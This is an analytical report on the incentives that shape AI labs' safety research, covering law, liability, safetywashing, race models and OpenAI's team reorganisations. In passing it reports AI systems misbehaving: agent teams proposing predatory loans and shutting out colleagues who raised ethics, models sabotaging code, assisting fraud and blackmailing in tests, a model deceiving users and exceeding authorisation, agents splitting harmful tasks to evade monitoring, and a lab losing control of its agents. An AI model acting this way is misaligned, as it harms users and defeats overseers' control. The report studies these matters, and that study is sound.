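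Anthropic's experiments in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and suggested financial health programmes. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and automatically offering to refinance their loans. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In some of the consultancy tasks, agents that ignored ethics stopped answering emails from those that raised concerns. The gap between single agents and teams was much smaller in the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.5, a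 later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent.

In their framework, Delaney and colleagues included the right explanation for this growth but gave it too little weight. They saw that multi-agent safety would become useful as companies sold more agents, but they expected unclear blame to hold the research back, since no company is obviously responsible for a failure among several companies' systems. But in some of the prominent failures so far, many agents were working for one company or running on one company's model. All the agents in the Hugging Face case were OpenAI's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which someone split harmful tasks among agents and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch them. In both cases, outsiders knew which company to ask for an explanation.

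Values may have played some part, because interest in multi-agent safety came before the products. DeepMind published a test of cooperation among agents in 2021, and Amodei and Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe were both on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board by 2024. But the Anthropic experiments and the funding call came only when agents were becoming a large business, so product value better explains the timing. The field also remains small, and Shen and colleagues write that the vast majority of safety research still studies one agent at a time.

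Delaney and colleagues' forecast for model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models built for research, was partly wrong. They thought this research could frighten the public and give regulators a reason to act. It could also hurt a company in court, since a company that demonstrably knew of a danger is more likely to be found negligent. But they also thought Anthropic might continue despite these incentives because its researchers had pioneered the work, and it did. In one experiment in Anthropic's index of alignment research, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also planned in 2025 to study deceptive model organisms.

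This is the best candidate for an effect of values, given Anthropic's stated plans from 2023, but there are less flattering explanations. The usefulness of model organisms for testing other methods may be enough to explain Google DeepMind's work on them. The harm to reputation may also have been smaller than expected. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The work came partly from Anthropic, which had already reported in 2025 that models including Claude would blackmail people in some test scenarios. Demand for Claude still exceeds supply, and a lab that markets itself as the careful one may even benefit from evidence that AI is dangerous.

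The forecast for safety by design appears to have held. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes three approaches: turning what a model has learned into formally verified code, building verifiable models of how an AI system affects the world, and assembling systems from small verified parts. One of its examples helps explain the neglect. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can write the method down as a program, but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. A system restricted to verified code would lose the abilities that people can't write down, which include much of what customers pay for.

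OpenAI listed no safety-by-design group among its teams in 2026, and Google DeepMind's agenda favours safeguards that fit current training methods. The British government had already put £59 million into one version of safety by design. Lack of product value and a belief that advanced AI will arrive soon both explain the companies' choice well, and this case is not enough to distinguish them.

The three incentives apply to every company that sells AI, so they don't easily explain why xAI has published no safety papers. But they may be stronger at some companies than at others. A lab that sells to banks gains more from looking careful than one whose users want a chatbot with few restrictions. If that difference explains xAI's lack of safety papers, a change in its customers should change its research, even under the same owner.

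### What the law asks for

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

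Neither law sets a research budget, and much of what they require is operations or documentation. A lab that already tests its models for help with biological weapons can comply by running the test again and writing up the result. A legal duty creates research only when nobody yet knows how to fulfil it, for instance if a lab must show that a model isn't hiding its abilities and no reliable test exists. Lawmakers tend to avoid such demands. China's draft rules of 2023 required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version dropped the phrase, probably because no model could meet that standard, according to Delaney and colleagues.

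The timing suggests that these laws didn't start the labs' interest in testing. The three leading labs had published safety frameworks by mid-2024. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research was concentrating on alignment and testing in papers up to March 2025, five months before the European duties applied. Companies could see the rules coming, though, and may have prepared early. They also have a reason to design the tests themselves, since they can then make them fit their own way of working or make them easy to pass.

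If the law did increase research, the effect should be easiest to see at a lab that had done very little before, such as xAI. xAI signed the safety chapter of the European code in 2025 but had published no papers on the Future of Life Institute's list by the end of May 2026. This is weak evidence against an effect, because research takes time and the European Commission couldn't fine a company under these rules until August 2026. A stronger test would be whether xAI hires researchers to build new evaluations or only staff to write reports.

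### Lawsuits and embarrassing findings

Strauss and colleagues claim that companies avoid studying or publicising harm done by their own products. They cite Character.ai, a chatbot company facing lawsuits alleging that its bots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers. They add that Meta later allowed more explicit romantic role-play with its own bots. No paper in their collection, whether from a company or a university, covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

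Their figures give only partial support to the idea that embarrassment is the cause. Companies publish less than universities overall, so the useful comparison is how often each subject comes up per 1,000 papers on generative AI. These rates follow from their counts, adjusted for shared authorship:

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and other errors | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
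| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |

Hallucinations are embarrassing and have already created legal risk, yet companies write about errors at twice the rate universities do. The obvious reason is that a more accurate model sells better. Companies fall furthest behind universities' rate on misinformation and medicine. They don't fall behind on persuasion and addiction, but that figure rests on six corporate papers, and the search also counted papers on reward hacking, which labs study for engineering reasons.

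These figures better fit a narrower version of the claim, that companies may avoid studying a harm when fixing it would reduce use of the product. Making a companion bot less absorbing reduces its use, whereas correcting a chatbot's false statements increases it.

Work published since the first Character.ai lawsuits is also evidence against a general reluctance to publish. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and released their findings in parallel. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which can be dangerous for someone in distress. In October 2025, two months after a teenager's parents sued OpenAI over his death, the company published an unflattering estimate that about 0.15 percent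 of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

But OpenAI released the figure along with evidence that it had improved the model's replies, so the publication also served as a defence. It showed how often users in distress turn to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT makes them better or worse. Finding out would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people who don't use chatbots. The argument about embarrassment is most plausible for this kind of study, because the result could be very damaging in court.

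Lawsuits are a weaker incentive for research on catastrophes, because a lab can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion research programme would halve that chance. The programme would reduce the public's expected loss by $5 billion, which is more than it costs. But it would reduce the lab's expected payment only from $1 billion to $500 million, so the lab would lose $1.5 billion by doing the research.

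*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several problems that distort a company's incentives to take care. One is that safety research has large upfront costs, but other companies can use the results. A disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so a lab that prevents one receives only part of the benefit. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which gives him a stake in the subject, but this reasoning doesn't depend on insurance. Market pressure works better for small accidents that happen to customers, because customers can leave. Reputation and liability should therefore tilt safety research toward frequent, visible failures and away from rare accidents that mostly harm people who aren't customers.

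### Safetywashing

A company can also get these rewards by relabelling work it would have done anyway. *Beware safety washing*, a forum post, compares this with marketing goods as green or humane, where a company that gets credit for the label has less reason to reduce the harm. Ren and colleagues measure the problem and describe three ways capability work gets labelled as safety research. People assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies report flattering scores for public relations, and researchers frame proposals to please funders. Ren and colleagues think reporting flattering scores is most common under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, so a new law could make more of a lab's research look like safety work without changing the research.

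The two alignment tests that Ren and colleagues found to be close to capability tests were part of a larger set, in which a higher score always means safer:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions used in oversight research (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Fairness in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
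| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the tests mostly tracked capability. A lab can raise its scores on the first three by training a bigger model, but that would tend to worsen its results on the last four. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one capability-related score as a safety result. The score came from a part of a bias test that the test's creators had included only for comparison.

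The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models. Such a high correlation doesn't prove that a particular project was mislabelled as safety research, because the score can still fairly compare two methods on the same model. The safety label becomes misleading when a company compares its new model with last year's and presents the whole improvement as safety progress.

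Later studies partly support these findings but also show how much the results depend on the choice of measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test when safe and unsafe records were given equal weight, but 0.16 when the scores were based only on how often the model recognised a harmless record. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

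The number of models tested also matters. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the safety tests, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation vanished with 18 models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their very high correlations are more trustworthy than the moderate ones.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by ratings from LMArena, the new name for Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had treated as an alignment test. Researchers will struggle to agree on what counts as safetywashing if the same users' votes measure alignment in one study and capability in another. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210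 safety benchmarks and found failures in how they connect scores to real risks, so a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test measures safety well.

Defenders of commercially useful safety work reply that a method protects nobody until a lab adopts it. Suppose one method cuts a certain harm by 20 percent and improves the product, so all ten labs in an industry use it. A second method cuts the harm by 60 percent but makes the product worse, so only two labs use it. If the labs are the same size, the first method reduces total harm by 20 percent and the second by 12 percent. RLHF is one safety technique that spread because customers liked the result.

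The reply is right about adoption but gives little guidance on how to spend a safety budget. Product teams would probably have developed the first method anyway, so safety researchers who work on it add less than the 20 percent suggests. The method also increases capability, which may raise other risks, as the biological weapons scores show.

A safety method can spread without improving the product, as long as it doesn't make the product worse. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude found fixes for ten alignment failures that didn't reduce the models' capabilities. Such fixes would count as safety research even under a strict definition, and a lab gives up little by using them. Commercial incentives do much less to encourage methods that make the product less useful, such as limits on how persistently an agent pursues its goals. A lab would adopt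 those only if the law, a customer or its own leaders required it.

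## Competition between labs

Competitive pressure is the part of a lab's choice about safety work that would change if its rivals slowed down. A frontier lab with no rivals would still have commercial reasons to limit that work. It would lose revenue each week it spent testing a finished model, and some safety research would cost more than it earned.

Suppose Calder, the invented lab from earlier, would test a finished model for 20 weeks if waiting cost nothing. Customers would pay for the model straight away, so even without rivals Calder would test for only 12 weeks. With a rival about to release something similar, it would test for five. Ordinary profit-seeking removes eight weeks of testing, and competitive pressure removes another seven. If all the labs agreed to slow down, Calder might restore the seven weeks lost to competition, but it would have no new reason to restore the other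 eight.

Outsiders can see the five weeks but not the 12, because nobody can observe what Calder would do without rivals. Much of the thinking about competition therefore relies on mathematical models of a race.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and an AI that doesn't work as intended causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

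Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1 both choose 80 percent safety, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team drops to 79 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent. A win is worth about 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, a loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams have an incentive to keep cutting safety until they reach 50 percent, where the two are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone.

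At the equilibrium, the world faces a 50 percent chance of disaster. The teams are also worse off, because each has a one in four chance of winning and succeeding, which is worth 1, instead of the one in two chance it would have with complete safety. Five teams would choose 20 percent safety. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would choose complete safety, because losing would be less bad.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the danger. Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams with an enmity of 1:

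| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A higher µ means capability matters more and cutting corners helps less. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the stronger team wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If it leads by 0.3 and chooses more than 30 percent safety, the weaker team can benefit from cutting corners and overtake it. With µ at 1, two random teams differ in capability by a third on average, so the winner averages 33 percent safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes the most risk when it is weak.

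This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When enmity is lower, risk can be lower if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. The model is therefore a poor reason for labs to hide their test results from one another.

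### Dividing up the compute

In the 2013 model, a team that invests in safety gives up only speed. Jensen and colleagues instead let developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance, which is closer to how a lab works. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Their model also allows for more capable systems being harder to make safe.

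That last feature can make a lab more dangerous even as it spends more on safety. Suppose a lab quadruples its compute for both safety and performance, so safety's share stays the same, and each kind of work improves with the square root of its compute. The extra safety compute alone would double the odds against a disaster. But performance also doubles, and suppose that this divides those odds by four. Overall, the odds halve. If they were 4 to 1 before, they are now 2 to 1, and the risk has risen from 20 to 33 percent.

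Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical competitors, cheaper compute lowers safety whenever this effect outweighs the benefit of the extra compute used for safety. Nobody has measured its strength in frontier models. Still, with Anthropic's budget for training, research and internal use growing almost fivefold in a year, a constant safety share is weak evidence that safety is keeping up.

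### Three labs and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's analysis of who should give up compute for safety, here with three competing labs. Each lab gives 5 percent of its compute to safety, chooses how much to give to capability research and leaves the rest for customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

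In this model, Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is about 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. Impatience to finish accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The prize accounts for the remaining 0.075.

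A common rule that set one pace for all three labs would remove the prize as a reason to hurry, because one of them would win it at any speed. At the pace that maximised their joint value, the labs would put 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research. They would take 69 months instead of 18 and face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. If only one lab slowed down that far, the other two would cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk would then fall by 18 percentage points to 57 percent, a little over a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

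Gan then raises every lab's safety share and lets the labs choose their pace again:

| Safety | Capability research | Left for customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% |

More safety research makes speed less dangerous without changing the reward for winning, so the labs speed up. Gan finds that they also speed up when safety research becomes a quarter more productive. The risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their pace, but because they race faster, it falls only to 66 percent. Across his cases of more productive safety research, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

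These figures follow from assumed risks, not estimates of real ones. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50 percent. The prize's large role therefore comes partly from these assumptions. In the main scenario, ending competition for the prize would remove 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but it would remove only 69 percent if the starting risk were 25 percent.

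The jump to 75 percent capability research also depends on leaving revenue out of the labs' goals. In the model, labs can take every chip from their customers without penalty, and they stop at 75 percent only because no customer chips are left. A real lab that did this would go out of business. For the same reason, the model can't explain why safety's share is small. A lab free to choose that share would move its customers' compute into safety, so Gan has to set the share in advance. The model does show how competition could waste part of a safety budget that a lab already has.

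### Testing time and staff

In the best-known report of competitive pressure on safety work, the Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI's testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that sources attributed the shorter testing time to the company's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

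City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on near-final models. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse. But some researchers told the newspaper that the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons, and a few days of testing leave little time to investigate a surprising result. The report is good evidence that OpenAI hurried, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason, since a company without rivals would also like to start selling sooner.

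Anthropic faced much the same rivals that winter but responded differently in at least one case. Days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff worried that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says Amodei told them to take as long as they needed. The model proved less risky than they had feared. Competition evidently left Anthropic some room to wait, though the article doesn't specify how long the check took.

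There is less evidence that competition moves safety staff into product work. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to new products. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* connects this to the company's plans for a stock market listing and to Altman's request that staff drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. The Financial Times also reported that senior members moved to other teams to handle cyber and biological risks, so its report doesn't show safety staff moving into product work.

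### The revenue race

OpenAI was losing its commercial lead during its reorganisation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue at $24 billion at the end of 2025 and about $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. ETV Bharat describes this as pressure on OpenAI, but cites nobody saying that it caused the change to the Preparedness team. OpenAI was also about to sell shares, and might have reorganised for that reason even if no rival had been overtaking it.

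That same month, OpenAI slowed down even though it was losing ground commercially, which a simple race model wouldn't predict. It said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it moved resources towards safety. Anthropic, which was growing faster, saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in, which explains the difference much better than the revenue figures do.

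The 2013 model fits the weaker labs only partly. It predicts that when teams know only their own capability, the weakest will take the fewest precautions. xAI, which entered the race late and has published no safety papers, matches this prediction. Meta has also been behind, but it rose in the Future of Life Institute's ranking in 2026.

### What the labs say about their rivals

Employees and executives openly describe the pressure to compete. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma in the headline is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does,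 although both would be better off if they cooperated. In November, Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* described a split between workers worried about the risks and managers intent on keeping their companies competitive.

Anthropic as a company made a similar argument in June, alongside the evidence on automated research in its *When AI builds itself*. As Quartz (2026) summarises it, a pause by one lab would only change who leads. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* recounts that Anthropic had also cited competition when it loosened its safety framework in February.

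These statements are useful evidence of what people in the labs believe, but blaming rivals is also a convenient excuse. A slowdown that bound everyone could even help the leading companies commercially. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the safety concerns are sincere, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper models that customers can download and run themselves. The employees who signed the petition have less to gain from such excuses than executives do, though many of these employees probably own shares in their company.

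Labs have also shown that they can slow down alone for a few weeks. In October OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next frontier model in January rather than November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was now moving more than 100 others. Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

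Neither case is a pure sacrifice. Altman described scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal decision, since users would not have liked the model. Anthropic's delay is a bigger concession, and the staff moves are among the clearest recorded shifts of people from capability work to safety and security. But the new share of staff working on safety can't be calculated without the size of the teams before and after the moves.

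The sequence comes close to the test in the definition of competitive pressure, because OpenAI slowed down and outsiders could watch what Anthropic did. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* argued in October that Anthropic now had a clear lead and could hold back its next large models in return. Anthropic's delay came the following month. It may have been a response to OpenAI's restraint, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September and presented the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard, so Anthropic might have done the same even if OpenAI had released its model on time.

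Other labs showed little sign of following. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least 10 to 12 models or updates from American labs in September and 16 models from Chinese companies. The American count includes minor variants, and developers had probably started most of these models well before the calls to slow down, so the count is weak evidence of how those calls affected training.

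### The race to the top

Competition can also spread safety work. In Amodei's "race to the top", rivals copy a lab's responsible practices because those practices win it customers, recruits or goodwill. This works only if rivals cannot ignore the lab. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's commercial weight will let it influence the industry's direction, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. The strategy therefore requires the careful lab to compete hard for customers and build frontier models, work that takes most of its compute.

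Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that this is risky when labs are close together. In their model, giving one developer slightly cheaper compute than its rivals can lower overall safety. The favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety only when its advantage is so large that the others can hardly compete. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes matters worse, while helping one that is much more worried usually makes them better. Anthropic's lead of a few months over other American labs looks more like the small advantage. However, the model leaves out imitation, on which Amodei's argument depends.

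Copying between labs is harder to establish than cooperation. Research on deliberately deceptive models is one example. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger planning such a model in July 2023, a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to test whether RLHF would remove the deception. OpenAI's alignment plan, published that same month, also included training misaligned models on purpose, and Google DeepMind planned to study deceptive ones in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reached the idea at about the same time, and some of their researchers had worked together before Anthropic existed, so the similarity may not be the result of copying.

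People also carry ideas between labs when they change jobs. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team and now reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her move gave Anthropic her expertise without any agreement between the companies. Such moves spread knowledge but don't add researchers to the field.

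The best-documented cooperation is the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Earlier that year, members of the Frontier Model Forum had agreed to share safety information. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details of how they share it are public. His list of members includes Meta but not xAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

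Labs can cooperate more easily on some subjects than on others. Felstead examines the fear of breaking competition law, which may deter labs from working together even when it is unfounded. Sharing a test for deception looks like ordinary technical collaboration, but agreeing to delay new models could look like a cartel restricting output. OpenAI has said it talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to América TeVé's *Anthropic y OpenAI alertan sobre la seguridad de IA*, but the joint work completed so far consists mostly of tests and shared information.

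Labs can also follow each other in weakening safety commitments, since a lab has less reason to keep a burdensome promise after a rival abandons a similar one. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's experts criticised weakened pause pledges from four labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Research that competition starves or feeds

Competition probably affects safety research most directly by reducing the time available for it. A rich lab can hire more researchers and buy more chips without delaying a launch, but any study of the finished model has to fit between the end of training and the release. This most limits open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour and interpretability studies of that particular model. Researchers can still study older models, but these go out of date quickly. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra,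 so a three-month study of GPT-6 Astra would have ended after its replacement was released.

Competition also discourages safeguards that make a lab slower or its product worse than a rival's. OpenAI, for example, uses extra compute to monitor its models, which a less careful competitor avoids. A lab under pressure may therefore be reluctant to monitor more of its models but keen to fund research on monitors that use less compute. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring 100 units of compute takes 20 more, so a method that halved this overhead would free ten units for other work.

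Competition also favors automated safety research, because it produces results quickly and uses tools that the lab is already building for capability research. *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, a manager with a launch date will find this kind of work easier to justify than a theory that may take years.

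Security research benefits the most from competition between labs, because stolen models and methods help competitors as well as criminals. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Even a lab with no interest in catastrophic risk would have good reason to take these measures.

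Competing labs have a reason to share safety findings and keep capability findings secret. A catastrophe at one lab could harm them all, so each benefits when its rivals adopt its safety methods, provided that those methods don't also make the rivals' models more capable. In Gan's model, the race would end if every lab immediately published its capability findings, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that in practice labs would publish with delays and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

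Keeping a model's written reasoning readable is especially hard for one lab to do alone. A lab that gives up a more efficient but less readable design loses performance, while a rival can adopt the design and take its customers. For this reason, Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would apply to all developers. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs have shared safety standards. His own company had already adopted a more efficient, less readable design in Astra. More money for research on readable reasoning would do little to change that choice unless the research made readable models as capable as their rivals.

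## Where safety teams sit and who can overrule them

When safety researchers object to a design such as Astra's, the result depends partly on who hears the objection and who can overrule that person. Suppose safety researchers at Calder want 500 chips for three months to study a danger that may appear in models two years from now. If their manager reports to the head of research, who also has to deliver the next model, that executive can weigh both demands and decide alone. If their manager reports to the chief executive, the head of research has to argue against the request in front of someone else. The reporting line determines who decides first, but others may be able to reverse that decision. The chief executive can overrule the head of research, the board can replace the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace the board.

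A lab's structure affects its safety research priorities only if the same people, with the same beliefs and the same rivals, would have allocated computing chips differently under another organisation chart. Nobody can run that experiment, but OpenAI's history is the best substitute because the company has reorganised its safety teams so often.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
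| May 2024 | Dissolves Superalignment | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | Closes AGI Readiness | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| February 2026 | Disbands Mission Alignment | Its seven employees join other teams |
| July 2026 | Puts all safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | The teams remain, with a new superior |
| End of July 2026 | Divides Preparedness by subject (OpenAI denies disbanding it) | Separate leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks |

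### Superalignment

OpenAI founded Superalignment in July 2023 to carry out its alignment plan. Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the team with Leike, and few research teams have had a more senior sponsor. But he could protect it only while he kept his standing at the company. In November 2023 the board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and failed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* mentions reports that Sutskever had compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team the same week.

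The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research and had begun doing so weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike complained that his team had struggled for compute. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the 20 percent of compute OpenAI had promised it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Leike's complaint, because a company can delay a release without giving its alignment researchers more compute.

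OpenAI's safety work continued. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told Goldman that the staff working on artificial general intelligence safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, but that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI also published more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's list. Papers appear months after the research, so some of them were probably the work of people who had already left. OpenAI seems to have lost a good deal of its capacity for long-term alignment research, but nobody outside the company can say how much of that loss was due to the new structure rather than the departures.

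### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, advised the company's executives and board on how well OpenAI and the world were preparing for artificial general intelligence. Teams he had led started OpenAI's programme of inviting outsiders to attack its models and produced its first system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

The team closed because Brundage left. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased about the industry, and that he had already told executives and the board what gaps he saw. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* takes the limits on publication as a sign that OpenAI was restricting what he could say about risk. Brundage himself wrote that he had helped write several versions of the publication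 policy and thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but that they had become too tight for him. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, and he encouraged people to work at OpenAI.

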